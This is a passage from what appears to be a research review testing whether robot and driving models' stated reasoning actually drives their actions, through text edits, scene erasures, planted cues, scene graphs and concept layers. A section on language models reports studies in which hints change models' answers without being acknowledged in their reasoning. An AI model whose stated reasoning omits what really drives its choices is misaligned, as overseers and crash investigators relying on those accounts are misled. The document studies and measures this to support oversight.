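| Wrong objects | 87% |
| Wrong spatial relations | 88% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gripper's commands differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but not in the direction the text specified. These percentages may overstate the text's effect, because a small early change shifts the timing of everything that follows.

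They also corrected the model's text automatically over 1,509 episodes, in a version of LIBERO with altered textures, lighting and clutter. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69% to 90%, but task success stayed at about 78%. In the uncorrected runs, the gripper moved as stated after only 9% of the texts that announced a grasp or a release, moved the opposite way after 15%, and barely moved after the rest. The opposite movements are the stronger evidence that the model's actions don't follow its text. The cases where the gripper barely moved aren't strong evidence, because the model may reasonably write "pick up the bowl" several times while the arm is still crossing the table.

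Most of the conflict with Trinh and colleagues disappears when we compare similar conditions. Their largest effect appeared when the instruction was wrong, a condition Karnik and colleagues never tested. When the instruction is correct, the model can get the goal from it, and evidently performs well without any other text.

The 20.8-point loss is harder to reconcile with Karnik and colleagues' result, because the instruction was correct in both experiments. If their 100 episodes were spread evenly over the four suites, Trinh and colleagues' earlier figures imply an average loss of about 8 points from naming the wrong objects. Karnik and colleagues' confidence interval for that edit runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Mixing the Goal tasks with others therefore explains much of the difference but not all of it, and the doubled markers or the choice of replacement names could account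 for the rest. The text probably influences a correctly instructed DeepThinkVLA less than the 20.8-point loss suggests.

### Corrections from a person

In an older experiment, a person gave a robot information it did not have. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one of the first robot policies to write out a plan before acting. It succeeded 32% of the time on the hardest tasks. The researchers then let a person comment on the plan once per run, rewrote the text to match, and kept the new text fixed for five steps. Success on those tasks rose to 80%.

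The policy's instruction was already correct, so this large effect shows that a written plan can influence what such a robot does. But the person chose when to step in and knew what had gone wrong, so the 48-point gain reflects expert help as well as the text's influence. A fair control would rewrite the plan at the same moments without improving it, since any change of text might stop a robot from repeating a failed movement.

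### Acting without writing anything

A policy can benefit from plans in two ways: by learning from them during training, and by using one when it acts. Training a policy to write plans and then stopping it from writing them separates these benefits. *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy that can act with or without writing a plan. A word at the start of the input selects one of three modes. In "act" mode the policy produces actions directly, in "think" mode it writes a plan first, and in "follow" mode it acts on a plan it is given. Half of the training examples used the "think" format, and a quarter used each of the others.

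On three of the harder tasks in a simulated set of stacking and placing problems, the policy did about as well in "act" mode, which leaves out the plan, as in "think" mode. Leaving out the plan also saved a good deal of time, since a comparison policy that always wrote plans was three times slower. Training on plans still helped in "act" mode. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 63% of trials in that mode, compared with 41% for a model trained on the same demonstrations without plans.

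Leaving the plan out sometimes lowers success. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on examples from which they randomly dropped the plans. On 90 simulated tasks, it reached 89.4% success without writing plans, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always wrote them. Chen and colleagues suspect that these tasks were so uniform that the network had memorised what the plans would contain. On more varied tasks with a real robot, switching the plans off reduced success, mainly because the arm picked up the wrong objects or hit obstacles. Extra computation doesn't explain the value of plans, because putting meaningless tokens in their place lowered success by 3.8 points on average.

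Yin and colleagues report that DeepThinkVLA reached 97.0% success on the standard LIBERO tasks with plans, while a version that never saw plans in training or in use reached 93.8%. That 3.2-point gap combines the benefit of training on plans with the benefit of having them in use. The team came closer to isolating the second benefit by restricting the movement of the arm's joints, a change the model had not trained for. Success then fell by 24.4 points with the plan available and by 27.7 with it masked, so having the plan reduced the drop by about 3 points.

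All of these comparisons measure whether the plan helps the policy succeed, but a policy that can succeed without its plan may still follow it. When Mazzaglia and colleagues replaced the policy's plans in "think" mode with better ones from the simulator's built-in solver, success rose. The text could therefore influence the arm, even though the policy's own plans made no difference to its success.

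This makes sense because a policy computes its plan from the images and the instruction, so the plan cannot contain facts that those inputs lack. At best, the plan makes some of the information in them easier to use. The solver had exact information about where the arm had to go, and Zawalski and colleagues' human helpers knew what the robot had got wrong, so their texts added new information.

Better plans also test faithfulness in only one direction. A policy might follow good directions but ignore bad ones because the images contradict them. Mazzaglia and colleagues did not insert false plans in "think" mode, so we can't tell whether an ordinary plan from this policy causes its next movement.

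## Changing the scene and watching both the statement and the action

Replacing a driving model's words can show that they affect its path, but not whether the pedestrian they mention contributed to the car's slowing. Testing that requires a *scene edit*, in which the tester changes what the agent observes, then lets it write a new statement and choose a new action. In Foutter and colleagues' example, where a fallen tree blocks the lane, the tester would erase the tree from the camera images and check whether the text still mentions a tree and whether the car still changes lanes.

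### Four possible results

| Statement | Action | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The tree affected both | Marks left by the editing affected one or both |
| Changes | Stays the same | The tree was not the reason for the lane change | Another cause, such as the car's recorded motion, was enough by itself |
| Stays the same | Changes | The tree affected the path without going through the statement | The two runs differed by chance |
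| Stays the same | Stays the same | The tree affected neither | The edited images still contained signs of the tree |

The conclusion is firmest when the action changes but the statement does not. If the wording is identical in both runs and chance is ruled out, the statement cannot have caused the difference in action, so a bypass path must have caused it.

A change in both the statement and the action, which developers would hope to see, does not show that the statement drives the action. In the earlier worked example, removing the pedestrian lowers the probability of braking from 89% to 11.5% and the probability that the model writes "pedestrian" from 95% to 5%. A car that braked at the same two rates without using its text would give the same results. The scene edit measures the pedestrian's total effect on braking, but not how much of that effect passes through the text.

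To separate the scene's direct effect on the action from its indirect effect through the text, in Pearl's sense of those terms, a tester must edit both the scene and the text. For example, the tester gives the car's model the street with the tree, but replaces its text with the text it wrote for the same street without the tree. If the car then stays in its lane instead of steering around the tree, changing the text was enough to change its path.

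### Erasing the objects a driving model names

Manalu and colleagues edited scenes as well as text, using real recordings from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They erased only objects that a model's own text gave as relevant to its manoeuvre, so each model had its own set of objects. They prepared the images in five steps:

1. Find the phrase that names the object, such as "the stopped truck", and check that it refers to a single physical thing that an editor could remove.
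2. Give the phrase to an object detector, which draws a box around the object in the first frame that shows it.
3. Turn the box into an exact outline and track it through the later frames, separately for each camera.
4. Correct the outlines by hand.
5. Have an image-generation program fill the outlined area with plausible background.

The researchers compared three programs for the last step. Five people rated a sample of the results for realism, removal of the object, removal of its visual traces and preservation of everything else. ObjectClear scored 4.61 out of 5, and the other two scored 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear can change pixels outside the object's outline, so it can also remove the object's shadow, reflection and glare. The researchers rejected any scene that still showed signs of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

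They produced edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. Each model then ran freely on its edited images, with the same motion history and instructions as before.

The new text never treated the erased object as still present. Alpamayo-1.5 had no failures in 157 cases, so its true failure rate is probably below 2%. This shows that the models don't invent these objects in their text based on the car's motion or on what usually stands on such a road.

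The paths were less reliable. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original statement was "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". With the truck erased, the statement became "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right", but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues report that the new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre.

This finding rests on the researchers' own inspection of the texts and paths. They don't report how many mismatches they found or how far the paths moved, so the problem could affect three scenes or a hundred. A count would be useful because this comparison avoids a weakness in their left-right agreement score. When a tester looks at a single path, a bend in the road can hide a small nudge. Here both paths lie on the same road, so switching from "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move the path to the left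 whatever the shape of the road.

The researchers also do not report running the combined test, showing a street with the object while inserting the text for the same street without it, or the reverse. They already had both texts for each street, so the test would need little more than extra computing time. It would measure how much of each object's effect passes through the text.

### What the eraser leaves behind

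An edited image can mislead a tester if the editing adds something that changes the path or leaves in something that keeps the path from changing.

Human ratings only partly address the first problem, because a network can respond to patterns that people don't notice. ObjectClear also edits each image separately, so the background it generates behind a truck may differ slightly between frames, or between two cameras that both show the truck. The raters' four questions did not cover these differences. DiffuEraser, one of the lower-scoring programs, works on video and is designed to keep the filled area stable over time.

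A control would help here, as paraphrasing does for text edits. The tester could run the program on an empty patch of road of the same size, or erase a parked car that should not affect the path. If the path shifts as much as it does when the truck disappears, the truck's absence doesn't explain the shift. Manalu and colleagues don't describe such a control for their images.

The second problem is that erasing a pedestrian does not erase what the pedestrian has already caused. A car in the next lane may still be waiting for someone who is no longer there, and the model's motion history may show that it has begun to brake. Manalu and colleagues kept the motion history so that only the images would differ. That is the right choice for measuring the effect of the images, and it follows Lewis's rule of holding the past fixed. But Song and colleagues found that a driving model can plan the next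 three seconds well from motion data alone. If the path stays the same after the erasure, the model may be continuing a manoeuvre that the erased object prompted.

This could explain some of the mismatches between the new text and the path. A tester could check by choosing moments before the car has begun to react, or by replacing the motion history with one from a car driving steadily.

Simulators avoid the editing problem because they can draw the same street with and without a pedestrian. However, their images are artificial, which raises the doubt already noted about Alpamayo's results in CARLA.

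### Describing the change instead of making it

Chembu and colleagues built CausalDriveBench to test whether driving models know which objects affect them. They sorted the visible objects in 850 real street scenes into three groups, defined by what would happen if the object were absent or behaved differently:

- An *active* object is one whose removal over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. A green light that lets the car proceed is active.
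- A *dormant* object has no such effect yet, but could acquire one within half a second through a single realistic change. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is dormant.
- A *distractor* is visible but has no realistic way to affect the car soon, like a van parked well out of the way.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a graph of causes for each scene and human reviewers corrected it, but nobody removed anything from the scenes. The reviewers changed 46% of the graphs, mostly because the model had put an object in the wrong group. In a later audit, a new annotator disagreed with only 3 of 365 answers. The audit shows that people agree about the labels, but no one can observe what the human driver would have done without the green light.

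The researchers generated 7,285 questions from these graphs. Some are about which object is constraining the car, and others are about whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, while guessing would score about 46%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. A score below chance is hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge, because it can result from a tendency to answer "yes" or from badly formatted answers. ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to the format of its answers.

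For 1,000 of the questions, they also made a reference path showing how the car should move in the changed scene. A language model made these paths using planning tools, and automatic checks rejected any that hit something or left the road. The tested models then had to plan a path for the same changed scene.

Unlike a scene edit, however, this test changes only the words in the prompt. If the question supposes a red light, the images still show a green one. A model that keeps its original path may be relying on its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them, which is often what a passenger would want. This result doesn't show that the model would ignore a real red light.

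The table shows results for five of the driving models. Path errors are average distances from the reference path. The "changed scene" column covers the 209 questions about the next three seconds, and the last column covers all questions with a reference path.

| Model | Questions right | Path error, original scene | Path error, changed scene | Path essentially unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 98.7% |
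| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 42.0% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m | 89.0% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 17.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 34.0% |

RecogDrive's last column shows that its path hardly moved in 89% of cases. The reference path did move, so the distance between them grew. This suggests a simpler explanation for RecogDrive's large rise in error than the one Chembu and colleagues give, which is that the model swerves wildly when told about a change. A tester should measure how far, and in which direction, the model's own path moves before describing its reaction.

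By that standard WiseAD did best. Its path changed meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, though it answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would.

### What thirteen models can show

Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled", because models that answer more questions correctly don't have more accurate paths. The correlation across the 13 models is −0.1, but this cannot support their conclusion.

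With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. Some of the models also share a language backbone, which leaves fewer than 13 independent cases.

The correlation also uses path error in the original scene, so it compares knowledge of causes with ordinary driving accuracy, not with the ability to adapt a path to a change. The published averages for the changed scenes give different correlations with error, about +0.30 for questions about the next few seconds and +0.67 for questions about the past two seconds. In those scenes, models that answered better tended to have paths further from the reference.

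That result is also weak evidence, because differences in how the models were built could easily produce the pattern. General-purpose models tend to answer questions well but are poor at writing out coordinates. On questions about the past, a model can also get a low error by defaulting to a short, cautious path.

A comparison between models cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its answers. Even if every model's path followed its own answers perfectly, differences in how well the models draw paths could still bring the correlation across models to zero. A better test, which could be run on the same data, is whether a single model's path adapts more often on the questions it answers correctly. A positive result would not establish that the answer influenced the path, but it would show that the two are associated within that model.

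More direct evidence about Alpamayo-1.5 comes from the experiment in which Chembu and colleagues inserted reasoning texts, with the doubts already described.

### Hiding regions of the image

Erasing the objects a model names can test only the reasons it gives. If the car is responding to the painted stripes at a crosswalk but its text mentions only pedestrians, the test will not erase the stripes.

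Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, search the whole image instead. They worked with π0.5, a robot policy that controls an arm. Their method blurs a random selection of image regions, computes the action again and records how far it has moved from the original. After 100 random selections, each region gets a score:

```
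score of a region = average of |new action − original action|²
                    over the selections that blurred that region
```

A high score means that the action tends to change when the region is blurred. Blurring several regions at once can reveal redundant causes that blurring them one by one would miss. If either of two cups is enough to guide the arm, the action will change only when both are blurred together.

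The choice of filling also matters. A black rectangle removes the information but gives the network an image unlike anything in its training. Zhang and colleagues therefore base their method on replacing a region with an average one, and in practice they use a blurred copy of the image. Blurring makes the input less strange, but a blurred cup may still be recognisable as a cup.

They then took the most influential regions and calculated what share lay on irrelevant parts of the scene, such as walls, reflections and objects unconnected with the task. The larger this share, the less often the arm succeeded, with a correlation of −0.77 over 41 tasks and five random seeds. Forty-one tasks are a much better basis than 13 models, but the correlation still somewhat overstates the method's strength, because it is the strongest of five that the researchers calculated with different cut-offs for "most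 influential". The policy had also trained on 18 of the tasks, and familiarity with a task could both raise success and direct the policy to the right objects.

The study compares images only with actions, but its scores would also help check a stated picture. If a car's stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, the region around the pedestrian should score highly. If a patch of road markings scores far higher, the stated reason omits a major influence on the path.

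Such a check would have to run after the drive, because scoring one moment took about five seconds, while computing an action took 0.08 seconds. It would also need care when two manoeuvres are equally good, because a small blur in an unimportant region might switch the car from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, which would give that region a very high score.

### Planting a cue the text should mention

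Researchers have tested whether language models leave causes out of their stated reasoning by adding a cause themselves. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably changed the answer, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The hint is a scene edit that adds something instead of removing it. A changed answer with no mention of the hint in the reasoning corresponds to a changed action with no matching change in the statement.

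*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as an expert's suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

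Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed the answer to the suggested wrong option in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied by hint. It was 79% for a leaked answer key but only 36% for a false reminder that the model had previously chosen the same answer.

The exact rates deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. The finding that omissions occur has held up, including in newer models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models,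 including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints influenced all of them, and the models often didn't mention the hints.

Zaman and Srivastava traced the effect of unmentioned hints through the reasoning text, showing that reasoning can affect an answer even when it omits the hint. They also generated many answers to each question. For one small model and the hint about a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach nearly 90% over 16 independent answers, and someone checking the log of a single drive has only one answer to read. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, generating more answers made little difference.

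Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but an autonomous agent gets much of its information from tools and sensors. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record a decision to follow it if the information had come from the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points.

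The problem may be worse with images. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that vision-language models rarely mentioned subtle image cues, compared with explicit text cues. Part of that gap may come from differences in how noticeable the cues were. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) also compares image and text cues, and cautions that they differ in salience and in the information they provide, so a comparison applies only to the cues tested.

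Song and colleagues mirrored a driving model's motion history, which changed the planned manoeuvre but not the reasons in the text. The mirrored history was in effect a planted cue. A similar test with images could add a faint feature that should not affect driving, such as a patch of discoloured road, and check whether the path changes when the text does not. This test would need the same controls as erasing an object, because a badly drawn patch could disturb the path simply by looking strange.

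## Tests on scene graphs and named-concept layers

In a structured situation picture, such as a scene graph, a tester can change one fact and know that nothing else in the picture has changed. An artificial patch in a camera image changes many pixels at once, and nobody can list everything about them that might affect a network's output. What a tester can learn from changing a fact depends on where the situation picture sits in the system.

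Some planners receive a graph as an extra input alongside their camera images and can ignore it, so editing the graph tests whether the planner uses it at all. Others pass every decision through a layer of named concepts. Editing that layer will nearly always have some effect, so the harder question is whether the names describe the information the layer carries. Someone may also fit a graph to an action afterwards to explain it. Editing that graph can't change the action, which has already happened.

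### Editing a small street graph

Suppose a car is following a bicycle along a two-way street at 5 m/s, and its planner receives this graph:

```
own car        -- in -->                   eastbound lane
bicycle        -- in -->                   eastbound lane
bicycle        -- in front of -->          own car
own car        -- behind -->               bicycle
oncoming car   -- in -->                   westbound lane
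traffic light  -- controls traffic of -->  eastbound lane
```

In *GraphPilot*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025) give driving models graphs of this kind. Like their graphs, this one records the relation between the car and the bicycle as two edges, one from each side. A tester who changes one edge must also change the other, or the two will conflict.

| Edit | New graph | What a planner that uses the graph should do |
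|---|---|---|
| Delete a node | No bicycle, and none of its three edges | Speed up |
| Flip a relation | The bicycle is behind the car | Speed up |
| Add an irrelevant object | A van stands parked in a driveway | Keep the same path |
| Add a relevant object | A pedestrian is in the eastbound lane, in front of the car | Brake |

Flipping the relation is a stricter test than deleting the bicycle. A planner that slowed whenever the word "bicycle" appeared would speed up after the deletion but stay slow after the flip. Adding the parked van tests whether the planner reacts whenever the input gets longer, as ORION did when researchers repeated the word "depicts".

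If the planner also has cameras, most of these edits make the graph conflict with the images, and a weak response may be sensible. A planner with no other source of information has to respond. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that produces planning data for robots, passes a scene graph to a solver, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the stated facts to a goal. No experiment is needed to show that this graph drives the plan, because the solver plans from it. If the graph omits a relation, such as which object contains or supports another, the solver may fail or return an inconsistent plan. SCOPE uses such failures to find and repair errors in the graph.

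A planner can depend on its situation picture and still use it badly. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a neural planner for the CARLA simulator that works from a list of objects instead of sensor data. The researchers moved, added and removed objects and watched how the planner's predictions changed. The planner has no camera that could reveal a deleted car, so these edits test *how* it uses the list. Based on the results, the researchers call for richer and less biased training data.

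### A graph that helps most when it is absent

Schmidt and colleagues ran most of their tests on LMDrive, a driving model that takes camera and lidar data and a written instruction. At each step they built a graph from the simulator's records, wrote it out as text and added it to the instruction. The version that worked best kept only the road users and the relations between them. They measured a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions.

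| Graphs in training | Graph while driving | LMDrive's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 42.9 as released, 41.5 after further training |
| No | Yes | 44.7 |
| Yes | No | 48.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 46.9 |

The scores with graphs are averages over three text formats. Training with graphs in the best format, a compact list of statements, raised the score to 51.8 when the model drove without graphs. Schmidt and colleagues emphasise this figure.

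After training with graphs, LMDrive drove slightly better when tested without a graph than with one. The researchers report 18 training runs for LMDrive, exactly enough for one run per combination of format, level of detail and prompt layout. The last two rows of the table therefore almost certainly describe the same networks, so comparing them shows the effect of removing the graph.

So the gain from training can't come from a graph that the model reads as it drives. LMDrive's language model stayed frozen, and training mainly changed the module that turns visual features into the language model's input. Training with graphs probably made that module pass on more useful visual information. Some robot policies similarly benefited from plans in training and later worked without them. A second model, BEVDriver, whose language model did adapt during training, gained one or two points from having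 the graph while driving, which is about as much as its score varies between repeated drives.

Two controls tested which parts of the graph had helped. LMDrive scored 44.1 after training with an empty graph and 46.0 after training with a graph that listed objects but no relations. It scored 51.8 with the complete graph in the same format, 5.8 points higher than without the relations, so Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the relations contributed substantially.

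This estimate is less reliable than it looks. The same relations in JSON scored 45.5, below the plain list without relations. The most detailed graph, which adds lanes, roads and traffic lights to those relations, scored 43.6, below the empty graph. Each score averages three runs, but those runs appear to repeat the drive and not the training, so chance variation in training a single network could account for several points.

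They also trained probes to read the relations from LMDrive's internal activations while it drove without a graph. Training with graphs raised a linear probe's accuracy from 77.2% to between 77.8% and 78.2%. More flexible probes gained more, reaching accuracies of up to 80.3%. A probe can show that information is available inside a network, but not that the driving depends on it. JSON gave the lowest driving scores of the three formats, yet it made the relations about as easy for probes to read as the plain list did, or easier.

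### Corrupting the graph

Schmidt and colleagues then corrupted the graphs that LMDrive received while driving. At the most severe level, they dropped 60% of the nodes and edges and gave 30% of the labels wrong values.

| Damage to the graph | Score, graph only while driving | Score, graphs in training and while driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 46.9 |
| Light | 42.4 | 47.1 |
| Medium | 42.4 | 46.1 |
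| Heavy | 41.4 | 47.3 |

They take the steady scores in the last column as a sign of robustness and suggest that training made the model less sensitive to errors in the graph. A simpler explanation, that the trained model hardly uses the graph, fits the scores equally well. The model scores 46.9 with the graph intact, 47.3 with most of it missing, and 48.0 with no graph.

Random damage to the scene graph can't show whether a model ignores the graph or uses it but tolerates noise, because the cameras still show whatever the graph omits. A tester could distinguish the two by adding a plausible false fact to the graph, such as a pedestrian in front of the car on an empty road. A model that uses its graph should slow at least a little, while a model that ignores it should drive on. The tester would need to measure displacement instead of the driving score.

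The model that had never trained with graphs lost 3.3 points when the graph was heavily damaged and ended below its score with no graph. Scores vary by about two points between repeated drives, so the loss may be noise. If the loss is real, this model responded more to the graph's contents, even though it drove worse.

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) reports the same pattern outside driving. The researchers drastically changed the meaning and structure of knowledge graphs, which are networks of stated facts, and models that took these graphs as input performed as well as before. People in a user study had trouble getting plausible explanations of the models' predictions from either the altered or the original graphs.

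Wrong facts also did no measurable harm in *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team gave LMDrive a written account of nearby road users, signals, distances and speeds, without retraining it. On a varied set of routes, many at night or in bad weather, its driving score rose from 32.5 to 42.7. It scored 38.7 with the same facts but without linking words such as "but" and "before". The team then introduced errors into the account. Distances were typically wrong by 5 metres, speeds were wrong by up to 30%, and a fifth of the road users were missing. LMDrive scored 45.1 with these errors, compared with 42.3 in matching runs without them.

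The account as a whole therefore had a large effect, but its accuracy did not. Li and colleagues suggest that an underestimated distance makes the car yield early, which is usually safe. The text may also only need to mention most of the objects, regardless of the numbers it gives for them.

Layout affected the score far more than accuracy did. When Li and colleagues presented the same scene information in the full question-and-answer layout of another driving system, the score fell to 5.6. They attribute this to markup that was absent from LMDrive's training. A change in driving after a structured picture is added therefore does not by itself show that the planner uses the picture's facts. The edits to the bicycle graph avoid this problem because they do not change the layout.

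### A real car that plans through named concepts

A designer can try to close the bypass path by making the picture compulsory. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with a system called CW-Net and tested it on a real car. Their original planner generates a set of candidate paths, computes an internal vector for each one, and scores each for how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net inserts a layer of named concepts just before that score:

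```
scene and candidate path → internal vector → concept scores → path score
```

The concepts are types of situation, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". The concept layer learns from labelled driving scenes, while the final layer learns to choose the same paths as the original planner. A dashboard shows the concept scores of the chosen path as percentages. Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because the path score depends only on the concept scores.

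In one road test, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The safety driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, that reading fell and the car set off again. This supports the dashboard's explanation, but moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have avoided this problem.

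Elsewhere the car braked beside a traffic cone while the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle. The team removed the cone, and the car braked at the same place with a similar reading. This shows that the cone did not cause the braking. Kenny and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the imagined vehicle did, but the test does not establish that. The architecture guarantees that some combination of concept scores favoured stopping, but another concept could have mattered more than the one that peaked. A direct test would set the "Approaching stopped vehicle" score to zero at that spot, leave the other scores alone, and see whether the planner still chose to stop.

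The cyclist tests exposed a bypass path outside the planner. The car stopped safely every time, but "Close to cyclist" never reached 1%. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the rider. Separate rule-based safety systems overrode the planner and stopped the car. The dashboard therefore reflected the planner accurately but was misleading about the car as a whole. The driver noticed the low reading and sensibly began switching to self-driving at lower speeds. A crash investigator with only the concept log could not have worked out why the car stopped.

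The planner also has a smaller gap. Its candidate paths come directly from the scene, not through the concepts, so the concept layer can only choose among them.

Kenny and colleagues also replayed the three situations for 120 people online. Those who saw the concept readings agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guesses, giving an average rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 among those who saw a generic explanation. This measures how well the readings persuade people, so a convincing but false reading could have had the same effect.

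### A compulsory layer with 23% precision

On data it had not trained on, the concept layer detected an average of 77% of the situations present (recall), but an average of only 23% of its detections were correct (precision).

Low precision doesn't refute the claim of faithfulness, because a planner can brake for a vehicle it has falsely detected. It also doesn't make the concepts meaningless, because high precision is hard to reach for anything rare. If a situation occurs in 2% of scenes, a detector that finds 77% of the cases and raises a false alarm in only 5% of the other scenes has a precision of 24%.

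The low figure does weaken the claim in another way. The architecture guarantees that a number inside the network affects the choice of path, but not that the number's name describes what it measures. If the unit named "Approaching stopped vehicle" also responds to narrow streets, it may well have caused the car to brake, but "the car braked because it detected a stopped vehicle" could still be the wrong explanation.

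CW-Net's design gives a more specific reason for doubt. Its training labels describe the type of scene, which is the same for every candidate path. The final layer can rank one path above another only if their concept scores differ, and a label for the whole scene can't account for those differences. The dashboard doesn't show the differences, because it displays only the winning path's scores.

### What else a concept score can carry

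Researchers call information in a concept score that goes beyond the concept's label *leakage*. For example, the score for "Close to cyclist" might be 0.91 on a straight road and 0.93 on a left-hand bend. A person would read both as "yes", but the next layer could use the difference to steer. CW-Net's driving stayed within 1% of the original planner's on every measure even though its concepts were often wrong, which would be surprising if the scores carried only the information in their labels.

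One test for leakage replaces every predicted concept with its true value, which removes any extra information carried in the predictions. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, tried this on simulated agents that clean up pollution and collect apples. Each agent estimates facts such as its teammates' positions and the location of the nearest pollution, and acts on those estimates alone. When Grupen supplied the true values at every step, the agents' average reward fell very slightly.

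Perfect information should have helped the agents, so the drop indicates some leakage. Grupen argues that heavy leakage would have caused a much larger drop. This is likely but not certain, because the benefit of correcting wrong estimates could have offset part of the loss.

Grupen also blanked out each agent's estimates about its teammate in a cooking game. In a kitchen where the agents had to pass ingredients across a counter, their reward fell almost to zero. In a kitchen where each could cook alone, the average loss was much smaller, because some pairs had learned to work independently. As with the robot arms, the scene must require the information for an edit to show whether an agent uses it.

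The teammate's orientation unexpectedly mattered a great deal. To check that the agents were not just reacting to strange input, Grupen replaced the orientation with values the agents often produced and with unusual ones. The reward fell in both cases. When retrained without the orientation concept, the agents relied mainly on whether their teammate was carrying soup.

A policy can't exploit fine differences between scores if it receives only a category number. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, applied this idea to agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. The method sorts an agent's internal vectors into 64 clusters, then trains a policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. In each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the cluster number with each of five alternatives. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials.

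The policy's only inputs are the cluster and which moves are legal, so the clusters could hardly fail to drive the agent's moves. Pravetz presents the test result as evidence that they do, but the 69.4% really measures how often different clusters lead to different moves. The clusters also have no names, so the test can't show that any description of the board is correct. The opponent seems too weak for the agent to need a correct description, since in a related experiment a policy that responded the same way whatever the board looked like won 97.2% of its games.

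Pravetz also measured how much each cluster mattered by making the agent play a random move whenever that cluster came up. Doing this for the most common cluster, which covered 33.0% of positions, lowered the agent's win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing it for another, which covered only 15.4%, lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. The size of the drop partly reflects how damaging a random move is in those positions. Still, a concept that appears often in a log may matter much less than one that appears half as often.

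A layer this narrow also discards a lot of information. When Pravetz applied the same method to the video game Breakout, the agent played no better than one that moved at random.

### Correcting one concept at a time

A person supervising a planner would rarely have time to correct all its concepts, and correcting just one can make the action worse. Suppose a planner brakes at 5c + r m/s², where c is its score for "stopped vehicle ahead" and r comes from an unlabelled part of the network. The planner habitually scores a real stopped vehicle at only 0.6, and during training r has settled at 2 to compensate. The planner therefore brakes at 5 × 0.6 + 2 = 5 m/s², which is what the situation requires. If a supervisor corrects c to 1, the braking rises to 7 m/s², which is too hard, even though the planner's picture of the situation is now more accurate.

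Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this intervention harm. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define it as:

```
harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error with no corrections
```

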